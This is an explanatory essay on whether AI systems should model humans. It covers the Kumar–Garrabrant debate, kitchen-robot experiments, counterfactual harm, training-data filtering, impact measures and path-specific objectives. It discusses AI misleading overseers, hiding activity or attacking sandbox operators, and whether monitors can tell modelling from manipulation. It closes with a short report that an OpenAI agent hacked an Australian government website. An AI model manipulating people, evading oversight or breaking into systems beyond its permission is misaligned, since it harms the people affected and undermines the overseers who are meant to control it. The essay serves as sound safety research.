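A system that accurately represents human values and acts on them is also open to threats against what people value. Someone who wanted money or computing power from an AGI could threaten to hurt people unless it complied. Kumar and Garrabrant see this as a security failure, so they list it among the risks from bugs. Yudkowsky adds that an accurate representation of human values would show which threat is most effective, which is the world people would hate most. Making the threat effective could also make that world more likely.

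One commenter objected that this has little to do with bugs, since anyone with goals can have those goals threatened. They suggested "surrogate goals" as a partial solution. Like Yudkowsky's decoy, a surrogate goal gives the person making the threat something harmless to target.

Another critic thought this approach conflicted with the whole purpose of alignment. If an AGI cares about what people care about, others can threaten it by threatening people. Such threats wouldn't work on an AGI that doesn't care, but the critic considered that AGI a worse problem for people and preferred the aligned one. Another commenter replied that an aligned AGI might still handle threats badly, and that developers should try to contain the damage. The critic answered that a reasonably intelligent aligned system would consult people before making an enormous concession.

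The critic's point limits this argument. The argument is still a reason to keep full human values out of an early system with a narrow task, which doesn't need to act on them, but it is a poor reason to keep them out of a system that will make large decisions on people's behalf.

### Simulated people and unintended agents

Kumar and Garrabrant share Yudkowsky's concern about mindcrime, since a model of a human could develop the properties that make humans matter morally. Suppose an AI tests thousands of ways of breaking bad news on a detailed simulation of a patient. If the simulation can feel distress, the AI has distressed it thousands of times without any human noticing. The argument applies mainly to detailed models of minds, since a table of commuters' walking speeds carries no such risk.

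One commenter emphasised that having preferences is different from being able to feel, and that only feeling matters morally. On that view, a system could predict someone's preferences very well without creating anyone who could suffer. Another thought mindcrime mattered mainly if alignment failed, because people with well-aligned AI would presumably stop it fairly soon. That reply gives most of the weight to the very long-term future and does little to address concerns about the simulated minds that would suffer in the meantime.

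Modelling people could also produce agents that nobody intended. To predict what a person with a plan will do, a system may search for a program that reproduces the person's behaviour, and some of the programs it considers may themselves make plans. If it selects one of these, it could end up with a component that pursues its own goals.

Kumar and Garrabrant say both arguments depend more than their others on the claim that modelling human preferences could create something human-like. They also think human models make unintended agents only slightly more likely. One critic agreed that the effect was small and doubted that it necessarily existed.

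### Telling physics from manipulation

The essay's remaining argument is that a good psychological model would make it easier for a faulty AGI to break into secure computers, hide its activities or mislead the people in charge of it. The model could help it predict what mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will miss and how they will react. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that modelling people is "very close" to manipulating them in the space of possible designs.

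One commenter called this magical thinking. A police data scientist might train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. It would be absurd to stop the project because the model was too close to one that plans the perfect crime. Prediction alone does not make the model dangerous, since it cannot choose or carry out actions. But a system that searches for plans could use the same predictions to find a crime that nobody would solve.

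In his conversation with Shah in February 2021, Garrabrant clarified what he meant by "close" and said that the essay had left out what he now considered the strongest reason. He worried mainly that overseers who looked inside a system could not tell whether it was modelling people or manipulating them. He also thought the two were close in the sense that a system doing the first might suddenly start doing the second, but this worried him less.

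To explain a diagnosis clearly, an AI medical assistant has to predict what the patient will misunderstand and which words will help. It could make the same predictions to mislead the patient and choose different words, so an overseer might see very similar reasoning in both cases. A system that designs transistors should not need to reason about anyone's misunderstandings, so any sign of such reasoning would be a warning.

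Garrabrant saw no hope of telling honest modelling from manipulative modelling, so he wanted to draw the boundary between thoughts about physics and thoughts about people. He thought researchers might learn to recognise that boundary with perhaps 20 years of serious effort. Overseers could accept a boundary that excluded some good behaviour, as long as it kept out everything dangerous and allowed enough useful work to get the world through the most dangerous period.

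For this to work, overseers must be able to recognise thoughts about people, but nobody has yet defined such thoughts precisely. Garrabrant used mutual information as a rough guide, but said that the right concept might not exist yet. He was also unsure what to do about reasoning about agents in general. An audience member suggested that an AI that understood agents in general might attack whoever was running its sandbox without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents frightening, though less so than reasoning about people, and did not know whether a very powerful system could avoid it.

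Garrabrant also accepted that building a system without human models creates a safety risk. If people do not teach a system how to reason, it has to discover a method through something like evolution, and the result may be alien and hard to understand. He did not claim to know whether this was more or less dangerous than a system that models people. He argued that the two risks were different in kind, that the risk from systems without human models might turn out to be lower, and that researchers should therefore work on both approaches. Shah would not have put resources into systems without human models.

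### "Very well" or "not at all"

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that it is important to do human modelling very well if it is a good idea, and best not to do it at all if it is a bad one. They do not claim to have settled which it is.

The conclusion follows if the middle ground is worse than both extremes, and there is some reason to think it is. A mediocre model of human values might be good enough for a system to find outcomes that people hate, but not good enough for it to avoid them reliably. Another danger, described by one commenter on the essay, is that developers who push hard to reduce human modelling might end up with systems that still model people to some extent, but implicitly and in ways that are difficult to understand.

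However, the risks come from different kinds of knowledge. Audits become less independent when a system has information about how its evaluators decide. The argument from threats depends on the system having information about what people value, and the argument from simulated suffering depends on it having detailed models of minds. A crane controller that models only workers' bodies largely avoids these problems. A flipped sign in its code could still make it aim for the workers, but a crane that cannot detect workers may hit them even when its code is correct. A rough model of people's bodies could well be safer for this task than none, even if it is far from "very good". Yudkowsky's proposal to give death and everything worse the same label is another compromise between modelling people in detail and not modelling them at all.

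Garrabrant's argument about oversight gives a better reason for a strict rule. A complete ban on thinking about people may be easier to enforce than a limit on how much a system thinks about them. But this argument supports a boundary that overseers can check, which need not exclude all knowledge of people. If overseers could distinguish thoughts about where people are from thoughts about what people believe, they could let a crane controller track workers' locations but forbid it to model their beliefs. But that distinction would be hard to maintain when the controller predicts where workers will go, because workers move for their own reasons.

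## The case that a system without human models harms people unknowingly

Critics argue that a blind system could hurt people without noticing. Their argument has three premises:

1. To avoid a harm on purpose, a system must represent that harm in some form.
2. Many harms to people depend on their bodies, their beliefs or their reactions.
3. A blind system represents none of these.

If all three are true, a blind system can avoid such harms only by luck, or because someone else has arranged its work so that they do not arise. It can cause these harms without being hostile or badly built.

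### How far the premises hold

A fence around a machine prevents injuries without representing anything. But someone who understood how the machine could hurt people had to put the fence there, and it protects only against the dangers they foresaw. The argument is about unforeseen dangers, where the system itself has to notice that something is wrong.

Representing what people believe does not guarantee that a system will act well on those beliefs. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tested language models on 91 stories about calendars, in which some of the 455 characters had out-of-date information. Claude, Anthropic's model, worked out the beliefs of all 455 characters but chose the best plan given those beliefs for only 309. The smaller Qwen-9B worked out the complete beliefs of just 66 characters but still chose the best plan for 227. One likely reason is that the characters'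 beliefs rarely changed which plan was best. In a similar set of 485 cases, a single plan based on the true calendars was also the best plan from the character's point of view in 96% of cases.

A system that ignores beliefs could therefore do well on most tasks but fail the few in which someone's beliefs are out of date, and anyone looking only at its average score would miss the problem.

Some harms can be described without mentioning people. For example, a system can prevent a deadly bridge collapse by representing loads and steel. This is much harder for harms that depend on what people believe. Klassen and colleagues list three ways in which an AI system can create false beliefs: it can tell people something untrue, do something that onlookers misread, or change the world unobserved so that a true belief becomes outdated. Only the first needs language. As an example of the third, if you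 know there is cake in the fridge and someone secretly eats it, you still believe the cake is there, but you are now wrong.

How much a system without human models misses about people depends on its design. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie would still understand bodies, so the argument applies mainly to its effects on beliefs and reactions. Hubinger's STEM AI would lack knowledge of all three, but it would also have fewer opportunities to act on people directly.

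### The kitchen experiments

The kitchen in Klassen and colleagues' simulation is a small grid with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. The robot works there first. In the basic version, it takes utensils from the corner cupboard and dishes from the right-hand one, cooks a meal, puts everything away in whichever cupboard it chooses, and leaves before the person comes in. The robot can see everything, but the person cannot see inside closed cupboards and has not watched the robot work. The robot and the person each lose one point for every action they take. The person loses 10 more for slipping on a wet floor, or 5 more for getting sick.

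The researchers compared three robots, all trained by trial and error. One received only its own reward. The other two received an augmented reward, which adds an estimate of how the person will fare once the robot has finished. Before the last step, the augmented reward is

r′ = α₁ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

and on the last step it is

r′ = α₁ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, sₜ₊₁)]

The symbols have these meanings:

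- sₜ is the state of the kitchen at step t, aₜ is the robot's action, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that results;
- r is the robot's original reward, and r′ is the augmented one;
- h is the history of what the person has observed of the robot's work, which is empty if they saw none of it;
- V(h, s) is the total reward the person can expect from then on, if they have observed h and the kitchen is in state s;
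- E is an average over the different versions of V that the robot considers possible, weighted by their probabilities, because it does not know what the person wants;
- α₁ and α₂ are the weights on the robot's reward and the person's;
- γ is a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less.

V depends on both h and s because what people have seen determines what they do, while the state of the kitchen determines what happens to them. A person who has seen no warning walks normally and slips if the floor is wet.

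The two robots with the augmented reward differed only in their model of the person. One modeled the person as able to see everything, and the other accounted for what the person could not see. The scores are the points the person lost because the robot had been there first.

| Robot | A: person wants dishes | B: person wants utensils | C: person wants dishes but checks only one cupboard | D: wet floor | E: expired food |
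|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no regard for the person | −7 | 0 | Task impossible | −10 | −8 |
| Assumes the person sees everything | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −8 |
| Allows for what the person can see | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot with no regard for the person put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. A person who wanted dishes looked in the right-hand cupboard first, then lost 7 points searching the other one. In experiment C, the person gave up after one cupboard, so the robot's shortcut left them unable to finish.

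The robot that assumed the person could see everything put all the items in the right-hand cupboard, because someone who knew they were there could reach them in fewer steps. This worked for a person who wanted dishes, which had been there all along, but a person who wanted utensils lost a point. The robot's good result in experiment C was partly luck, because someone who wanted utensils and checked only the corner cupboard would have left without them.

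Experiment D is the wet-floor example, in which both of these robots knocked over the sign. In experiment E, the person only needed to go to the fridge, but the right-hand cupboard contained expired food. Both robots left the cupboard door open. The person saw the food, could not tell that it was bad, and ate it, losing 3 points for the extra time and 5 for getting sick. The person correctly believed there was food in the cupboard, but this belief still led to harm.

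The robot that allowed for what the person could see put everything back where it had been, and lost 4 points by doing so. It also walked around the sign and closed the cupboard with the expired food inside. It scored 0 even in experiment C, where it wrongly expected the person to check both cupboards, because putting the dishes back was the right choice whether or not they did.

The robot with no regard for the person misled them about the dishes and the floor simply by saving itself a few steps. A system without a model of people could mislead them in the same way, without aiming to.

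A wrong model of a person can also be as bad as none. In experiments D and E, the robot that overestimated what the person could see did exactly as badly as the one that ignored the person, and in B it did slightly worse. A crane controller could make the same kind of mistake if it modeled workers as always seeing the load coming.

Even a correct model protects people only if the system gives their interests enough weight. The researchers set α₁ and γ to 1 and α₂ to 4.01, so a point lost by the person counted about four times as much as one lost by the robot. With everything in the corner cupboard, the person loses 7 points if they want dishes and none if they want utensils. The robot assigns these equal probability, so the person's expected loss is 3.5 points, while the robot loses 4 by putting everything back. With equal weights, a robot with a correct model of the person would still do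 better to leave everything in the corner cupboard.

The experiments show that such accidents can happen, but not how common they would be. The researchers specified the person's possible ways of acting by hand and gave the robot the probability of each. A real robot would have to learn these, and the researchers suggest it might use a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. The experiments also included only one person, who arrived after the robot had finished, whereas real settings contain many people whose interests may conflict.

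A more realistic robot would need a better model of belief. In standard logical models, people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, but real people forget things, miss implications and contradict themselves. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a robot might one day ask an advanced language model what people would believe in a given situation. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reports that leading models can already plan actions that change what others believe, and are more likely to succeed when the change is not deceptive. It also warns that the steps a model takes to change a belief could themselves have harmful side effects.

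### Counterfactual harm

The kitchen scores compare how the person did with how they would have done if the robot had never been there. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns a similar comparison into a general definition of harm.

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. A gentle drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A risky drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%. If 1,000 patients take the gentle drug, it cures 600, and half of the remaining 400 recover on their own, so 800 survive. The risky drug also leaves 800 survivors. A system that compares only survival rates cannot tell the drugs apart. Doctors prefer the gentle one because it never kills anyone who would have lived, whereas about 100 of the 200 patients killed by the risky drug would have recovered without it.

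On this definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off had the system taken some default action, such as giving no treatment. For a limited set of possible outcomes, the amount of harm is

h = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action taken, x is the situation and y is the actual outcome. The default action is ā, and y* is an outcome it might have produced. P is the probability of y* given what actually happened, and the sum covers every possible y*. U measures how good a result is for the person. The maximum leaves out cases where the person would have done worse under the default action, since those count as benefits.

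Let U be 1 if the patient lives and 0 if they die. A patient killed by the risky drug would have had a 50% chance of living without it, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm is 0.1 per patient, compared with 0 for the gentle drug.

The paper proves that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its overall advantage over the default. The risky drug has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, while the gentle drug has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm. Both therefore have an advantage of 0.3, and a system that maximises U has no reason to prefer either. Developers can make it prefer the gentle drug by having it maximise U − λh, where h is the harm and λ sets how strongly the system avoids it.

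This can change a decision with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied the definition to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, built from clinical trials, with no treatment as the default. The dose that reduced symptoms most was 19.3 mg a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, lowering the dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

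The main theorem concerns what the paper calls factual objectives, which depend only on the situation, the action and the outcome, not on what would otherwise have happened. For any such objective, the relation between actions and outcomes can change in a way that makes the objective favour needlessly harmful actions. An action is needlessly harmful if another would serve the person at least as well with less expected harm. Retraining the system after the change does not solve the problem if its objective stays the same. The theorem requires only that the person's preferences depend at least partly on outcomes.

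For example, raters could teach a medical system to avoid the risky drug by scoring deaths that follow it lower than deaths that follow the gentle drug. If the disease later changed so that the gentle drug became the one that killed people who would otherwise have lived, the same scores would push the system towards the more harmful drug.

The theorem does not mention human models, so it supports the case against blind systems only indirectly. To calculate harm, a system needs U, a description of what is good for the person, and a causal model of how its actions affect them. A completely blind system has neither, but U need not describe anyone's mind. In the drug example, U records only whether the patient lives, so knowledge of bodies is enough. The theorem also applies to systems that know a lot about people, if their training rewards only factual objectives. Richens and colleagues say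 that all standard machine learning algorithms, including those trained on human feedback, use such objectives.

The definition leaves difficult choices to the developer, such as which default action to use. A doctor can look harmless compared with no treatment but negligent compared with normal medical practice. The main proofs also assume that the causal model is known, although the researchers can put an upper limit on the harm when it is not. The theorem shows that a damaging change exists for every factual objective, but does not show that such a change is likely. A rival definition from other researchers counts an action as harmful if it leaves the person below a set standard and another action would have done better. Richens and colleagues argue that this definition sometimes labels harmless actions as harmful and is impractical for all but simple models.

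### Recognising harm without having seen it

A system might learn to recognise harms that its developers kept out of its training. The most direct evidence on this comes from research on language models and toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenity, which developers often filter out of training data.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) that removing more toxic text from the training data made their models produce less of it, but also made them worse at identifying it. The models that identified toxicity best were trained on data from an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents instead. These differences persisted even though the researchers trained every model on labelled examples before testing it.

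Having less training text could explain part of the effect, but a comparison of sources suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. Books made up about 7% of one dataset and were its most toxic source, and removing them lowered the score for identifying toxicity by 1.3%. Removing academic papers, which made up 13%, had no effect on that score. The 1.3% drop is small, however, and the models are tiny by today's standards.

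In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of shrinking data by training small models on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. As the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25%, the models became steadily better at detecting toxicity. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these separated toxic from harmless text slightly more accurately in the model trained on the most 4chan text.

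One explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions in its internal activity, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones. More examples of a concept give it a more distinct direction, which makes it easier to detect and easier to suppress without affecting anything else.

The researchers tested this by steering the models' internal activity away from toxicity while the models generated text. Without steering, a model trained on 10% 4chan text was more toxic than one trained only on clean text, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. With weak steering, its score fell to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the clean model. Even strong steering lowered the clean model's score only to 19.8, and it did more damage to the model's general language ability. The advantage of training on 4chan text shrank when its share rose above 10%.

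Developers can also teach a model about harmful material without showing it the original. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages with explanations of what was wrong with them, partly because deleting the pages would leave gaps in the trained model's knowledge. In one example, a caption about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Combined with filtering, examples of refusals and tags marking unsafe text, the rewriting reduced the share of attempts that drew harmful answers from the model from 38.8% to 8.4%. The figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the rewriting.

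However, these findings may not apply to every kind of harmful material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model may need to see bad examples to learn to resist a tendency, such as being abusive, but not to stay ignorant of precise scientific facts. They base this partly on their success in removing information related to biological threats.

Rathi and Radford (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical words and passages from the training data of language models. The models could still tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as models trained on unfiltered data, and the gap was smaller for larger models. After further training, the version trained with a blank marker in place of medical text refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing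 noticeably more ordinary requests.

But the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models had learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar words. That is enough to recognise medical text, which has its own vocabulary, but not toxic text, which often consists of ordinary words used hurtfully.

The same distinction affects whether a blind system could notice a problem. It might notice that a conversation about grief was unlike anything in its training, and stop or ask for help. But many everyday harms are more like toxicity than medicine in this respect. A plate in the wrong cupboard would not look unfamiliar, because both are ordinary objects, and the harm comes from how they relate to what someone believes.

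This is only an analogy, since none of these experiments tested a system that knew nothing about people. Even the filtered models had read enormous amounts of human writing.

### Can safeguards leave people out?

A system without human models would not need to recognise harm if something else reliably prevented it. Kumar and Garrabrant mention safeguards that do not rely on such models, including containment, precise formal specifications, and impact measures, which penalise a system for changing the world too much. They acknowledge that impact measures make most sense for systems acting in the real world, which are likely to need human models anyway.

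Containment stops a system from acting directly, but its work still affects people once someone uses it. If a contained system designs a staircase without knowing how people walk, the steps may be a dangerous height. An engineer can catch the mistake, and as Kumar and Garrabrant argue, the engineer's approval means more if the system was not trying to win it. But people's safety then depends on the engineer recognizing the danger, and a system that doesn't know how people walk cannot point out which part of its design needs the closest look.

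Fixed constraints work similarly. A rule that stops a machine whenever anything comes within two metres needs no model of people while the machine is running, but whoever chose that distance had to consider how fast people move and how badly the machine could injure them. The rule gives the machine very little information it could use to manipulate anyone, so it keeps most of the benefit of blindness. But it does not prevent injuries that the designer did not foresee, or false beliefs.

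A penalty on change would have worked very well in the kitchen experiments. The scores measure how much worse off the robot left the person, so a robot that cooked its meal and left everything else as it found it would have scored 0 in all five, without any model of the person. This is a serious problem for the critics, because the solution to their best example seems not to involve people at all.

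But someone has to decide what "everything" includes. Cooking uses up ingredients, heats the oven and moves the air around the room. The rule must ignore these changes while counting changes in the position of the plates, the sign and the cupboard door. The physical size of a change is a poor guide to whether it matters. Boiling a kettle disturbs an enormous number of molecules and usually harms nobody, while changing someone's password alters a few bytes and can lock them out of their bank account.

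One commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay argued that this is how human values enter impact measures. The measures have to treat some states of the world as equivalent, and designers usually group them by what people care about. The commenter suggested that perhaps only quantum field theory was free of human concepts. Another replied that the aim was to avoid particular dangers, such as manipulation, and that ruling out everything except fundamental physics was the wrong standard. The reply is persuasive for simple cases, because a list of objects to leave alone reveals little about how anyone thinks. But someone who knows what matters in that kitchen has to write the list, and a different kitchen may need a different one.

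Klassen and colleagues explain that some methods avoid such a list by having a system protect its own future abilities. If it breaks a vase, for example, it can never again do anything that requires an unbroken one. But a robot that can see into every cupboard loses almost nothing when it moves the dishes, so this method may not protect a person who can't see inside. Another method rewards a system according to how well the system itself would do in the other agent's place. This works only if the two have fairly similar goals, and a robot that cannot slip or get food poisoning would be a poor stand-in for a person.

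General caution can even cause harm. Richens and colleagues give the example of Alice, who invests $80 for an expected return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant that penalises uncertainty never chooses the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels her investment. It treats the ordinary ups and downs of the market as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, with Alice's original investment as the default, never lowers her expected return.

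Another commenter on the essay doubted that an impact measure could be both safe and useful. A preference for small changes contains very little information about what people want, so a penalty strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably stop the system from doing anything. A weaker penalty would allow small changes with serious consequences, such as a new password. To tell useful changes from harmful ones, the system needs more information about what people want, and each addition makes it less blind to people.

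## The case for keeping human models and overseeing their use

Rohin Shah thinks powerful AI systems will contain human models, and that safety researchers should work out how to handle them. He expects a system without such a model to be much less useful. He also thinks people can make a system safer by judging how it reasons, although this teaches the system about its judges. Other researchers have looked for ways to remove a system's incentive to manipulate people without removing its knowledge of them.

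### Choosing one behaviour out of many

In a comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, Shah starts from the point that an AI system could behave in a huge number of ways. Users want very few of them, so something has to narrow the choice. One bit of information rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so picking one behaviour out of N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits.

Suppose a robot has to put away ten kinds of item in two cupboards. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible arrangements, and the person who uses the kitchen wants one of them. Learning that plates go on the right leaves 512 arrangements, learning that mugs go on the left leaves 256, and ten such facts leave only one. The robot can then put everything where the person wants it. It can also predict which cupboard the person will open for each item, so it could put an item where the person won't look.

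Some of the bits can come from elsewhere. If three of the items are too heavy for the left-hand shelves, mechanics supplies three bits and leaves 128 arrangements, but the other seven bits still depend on the person. The robot might also start with good guesses. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the number of bits needed on average is the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possibility. A robot that is 90% sure where each item goes needs about 0.47 bits per item, or 4.7 for all ten. But if its confidence comes from knowing how people usually arrange their kitchens, it already has a human model.

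Shah counts any information about the wanted behaviour, however vague, as a human model. A general preference for low-impact plans supplies only a few bits of this information. He is more hopeful about systems that learn from the state of the world, because a kitchen that someone has already arranged shows where most things belong. A robot can copy the arrangement without a theory of psychology, but it is still copying a record of someone's habits.

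Shah concludes that the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. A system that understands this well enough can model people, which brings back the problems Kumar and Garrabrant described. Avoiding those problems means accepting a less useful system. To illustrate this trade-off, Shah compares Apple's voice assistant Siri with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. He adds that containment and impact measures appear to work without human models only because researchers argue that they are safe and leave open whether they are useful.

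This argument takes into account the amount of information a system has, but not what the information is about. A robot can use ten facts about cupboards to predict some of a person's behaviour, but not how the person responds to flattery. A protein-folding program needs hardly any information about people, and Shah agreed in 2021 that such programs do good scientific work without it. His argument is stronger for open-ended jobs, such as running a household, where nobody can list in advance which facts about people will matter.

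### Who could afford a weaker system

Even if blind systems are safer, someone has to choose them over more capable ones. Shah sees two ways this could happen. Governments and companies might coordinate so well that nobody builds the more capable kind. Or one developer might get far enough ahead to use a blind AGI for a "pivotal act", the AI safety term for an action that decisively improves the world's position, such as stopping anyone else from building dangerous AI. Christiano's comment on Arbital had raised the same difficulty about the behaviorist genie.

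A developer who was far ahead would face another problem, because its AI would have to help change the course of world events without being able to consider how governments or the public would respond. People would have to make the plans, and the AI would contribute some specific advantage, such as a powerful new technology. Shah thought this would be particularly hard to do, though he said he had no strong argument beyond intuition.

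In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant claimed that an AI might be able to do scientific and engineering work without human models, that this might be enough to save the world, and that it might be considerably safer. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each claim. They differed more about the alternative, overseeing systems that learn from people, which Shah thought was over a hundred times more likely to work. Garrabrant was not satisfied with any of the options and wanted to keep several open.

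How much blind systems add depends on how likely oversight is to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that oversight has a 50% chance of success and blind systems have an independent 5% chance. Pursuing both raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50% to 52.5%. If oversight has only a 5% chance, pursuing both nearly doubles the total, from 5% to 9.75%. Two people who agree about the prospects of blind systems can therefore disagree about whether to fund them because they disagree about the prospects of oversight.

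### How judging a system's reasoning teaches it about its judges

When a trainer gives a bridge-design system feedback only on results, a program can check whether each design bears the required load, and the answer depends little on the trainer's opinions. But a design can pass because the system exploited a flaw in the simulator or used a method that will fail on the next bridge. Process-level feedback lets the trainer read the system's reasoning and reward sound methods before unsound ones cause damage.

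Nobody has written down a complete rule for good reasoning, so the trainer giving this feedback has to rely on judgement and rewards steps that seem clear and plausible. The system's reward then depends on that judgement, and training reinforces whatever helps the system predict it.

Feedback on each step also carries more information. A pass or fail mark on the finished design carries at most one bit, while marking each of 20 steps as good or bad can carry up to 20. Some of those bits reflect what the particular trainer notices or overlooks, so the system can learn a good deal about its evaluators even if its task involves only steel.

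Shah said he had not appreciated this point before talking to Garrabrant. He had first claimed that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, whatever the source of its feedback. He came to accept that for physics, process-level feedback might multiply the amount of human information by ten, a number he admitted he had made up. For sales or marketing, which already require much knowledge of people, he guessed it would add about 1%.

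This affects some of the main methods proposed for supervising advanced AI. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer those, and a new model learns to reproduce the combined result. A developer could stop judging the reasoning in such methods and score only the final answers. Shah said that debate would then be a two-player game of the kind AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. He and Garrabrant agreed that supporters of these methods would find that version unexciting.

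Garrabrant also considered whether trainers could pass on good reasoning without passing on much about themselves. People might have a core method of making decisions that isn't specific to humans, even if they can't write it as code. He suggested that iterated amplification, done properly, should work almost as well with well-intentioned aliens instead of human trainers. But he didn't know whether such a core method exists. He also thought that overseeing a system draws on much more of what makes people human than solving differential equations does.

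If no such core exists, the developer faces the choice Garrabrant described, between a system whose alien reasoning nobody guided and one whose reasoning was shaped by people it could then manipulate. He wanted researchers to work on both approaches because he did not know which risk was greater.

Shah expected oversight to be good enough to prevent manipulation. It could include adversarial training, in which developers look for situations that make a system misbehave and train it to behave well in them. Overseers could also inspect the concepts a network has learned, or test what a system would have done in different circumstances. Shah was much more afraid of systems without models of people once they became far more intelligent than people.

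### Keeping the knowledge and removing the incentive

A developer can also try to ensure that a system gains nothing by manipulating people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to do this for "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to harm deliberately and hard to specify a reward for. Political beliefs are one example, since few people would want a company to specify which beliefs its recommendation system should encourage. But leaving beliefs out of the reward does not protect them, because the system may still get more clicks by changing them.

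To find such incentives, the researchers draw a causal influence diagram. It has nodes for the system's action, its reward and the relevant parts of the world, with arrows that show what affects what. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, had shown that such a diagram reveals what a system could have an incentive to observe or control. In a simplified diagram of a recommendation system, the action affects the reward in two ways:

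- recommendation → clicks
- recommendation → user's preferences → clicks

The direct path rewards the system for finding something the user already likes. The path through preferences rewards it for changing what the user likes. Farquhar and colleagues train the system on the direct path alone. In simplified notation, an ordinary objective scores an action a by U(a, Zₐ), where Zₐ is the delicate state that results from the action and U is the total reward. The path-specific objective scores it by

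U(a, Z_ā)

where ā is a default action and Z_ā is the delicate state that would have followed from it. The system gets no credit for any change it makes to Z, so it has no incentive to control Z.

Developers have to estimate Z_ā, ideally by simulating what would have happened under a trustworthy policy. If they can't, they can assume that preferences change at a natural rate, or freeze them at their current value. The system may still have a lot of information about the user, and it can respond when preferences change for other reasons.

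In a toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river to get through. An ordinary agent does so. The path-specific objective scores the short route as though the person were still blocking it, so that route earns nothing and the agent takes the long one.

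If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, and its objective gives it no reason to help the person out. In this example, developers could deduct 11 points for barging, but nobody knows how to write such a penalty for changes in someone's political beliefs.

The researchers then tried a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more loyal to the service when they clicked, and more interested in the topics they saw. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty. Compared with ordinary training, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15% to the training time.

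Preferences still drifted. Even a system that recommended articles at random changed them somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed users the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that removing an incentive is enough only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They think stability is hard to prove. A system could radicalise users just by recommending the articles that interest them most, if those articles happen to be radicalising.

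Developers also face practical obstacles. They have to draw the diagram, decide which parts of the world are delicate, and find a way to observe things like beliefs. Experiments generally cannot measure path-specific effects over more than one step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions for those.

The method could also undo the good behaviour of Klassen and colleagues' most careful kitchen robot, which left the wet-floor sign standing because its reward included how the person would fare. Suppose a developer marked the person's beliefs as delicate and chose a default in which the sign stayed up. Training would then score the shorter route as though the person still knew about the water, so the robot would have no reason to leave the sign up. The method removes the incentive to influence people's beliefs, including the incentive to keep them well informed.

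### What developers now ask of their models

The leading companies have kept human models and written rules for how their systems should use them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains the reasoning behind the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's own goal is to benefit humanity, but it wants its models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. The chain consists of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Otherwise, the company argues, it would be training models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society.

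This approach gives a model the detailed knowledge of human values that Yudkowsky wanted to keep out of early AGIs, without directing the model to reshape the world to fit those values.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The new version treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. But OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. A model can't work out what someone intended without some understanding of what they believe and want. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude relies on the same ability, since Claude is meant to consider people's underlying goals as well as the wording of their requests.

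Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The draft puts human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to fail rather than work around the rules. A model still needs some understanding of people to follow the code, because no list of rules covers every case. For example, a model that finds a page locked has to recognise that someone probably locked it on purpose.

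### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

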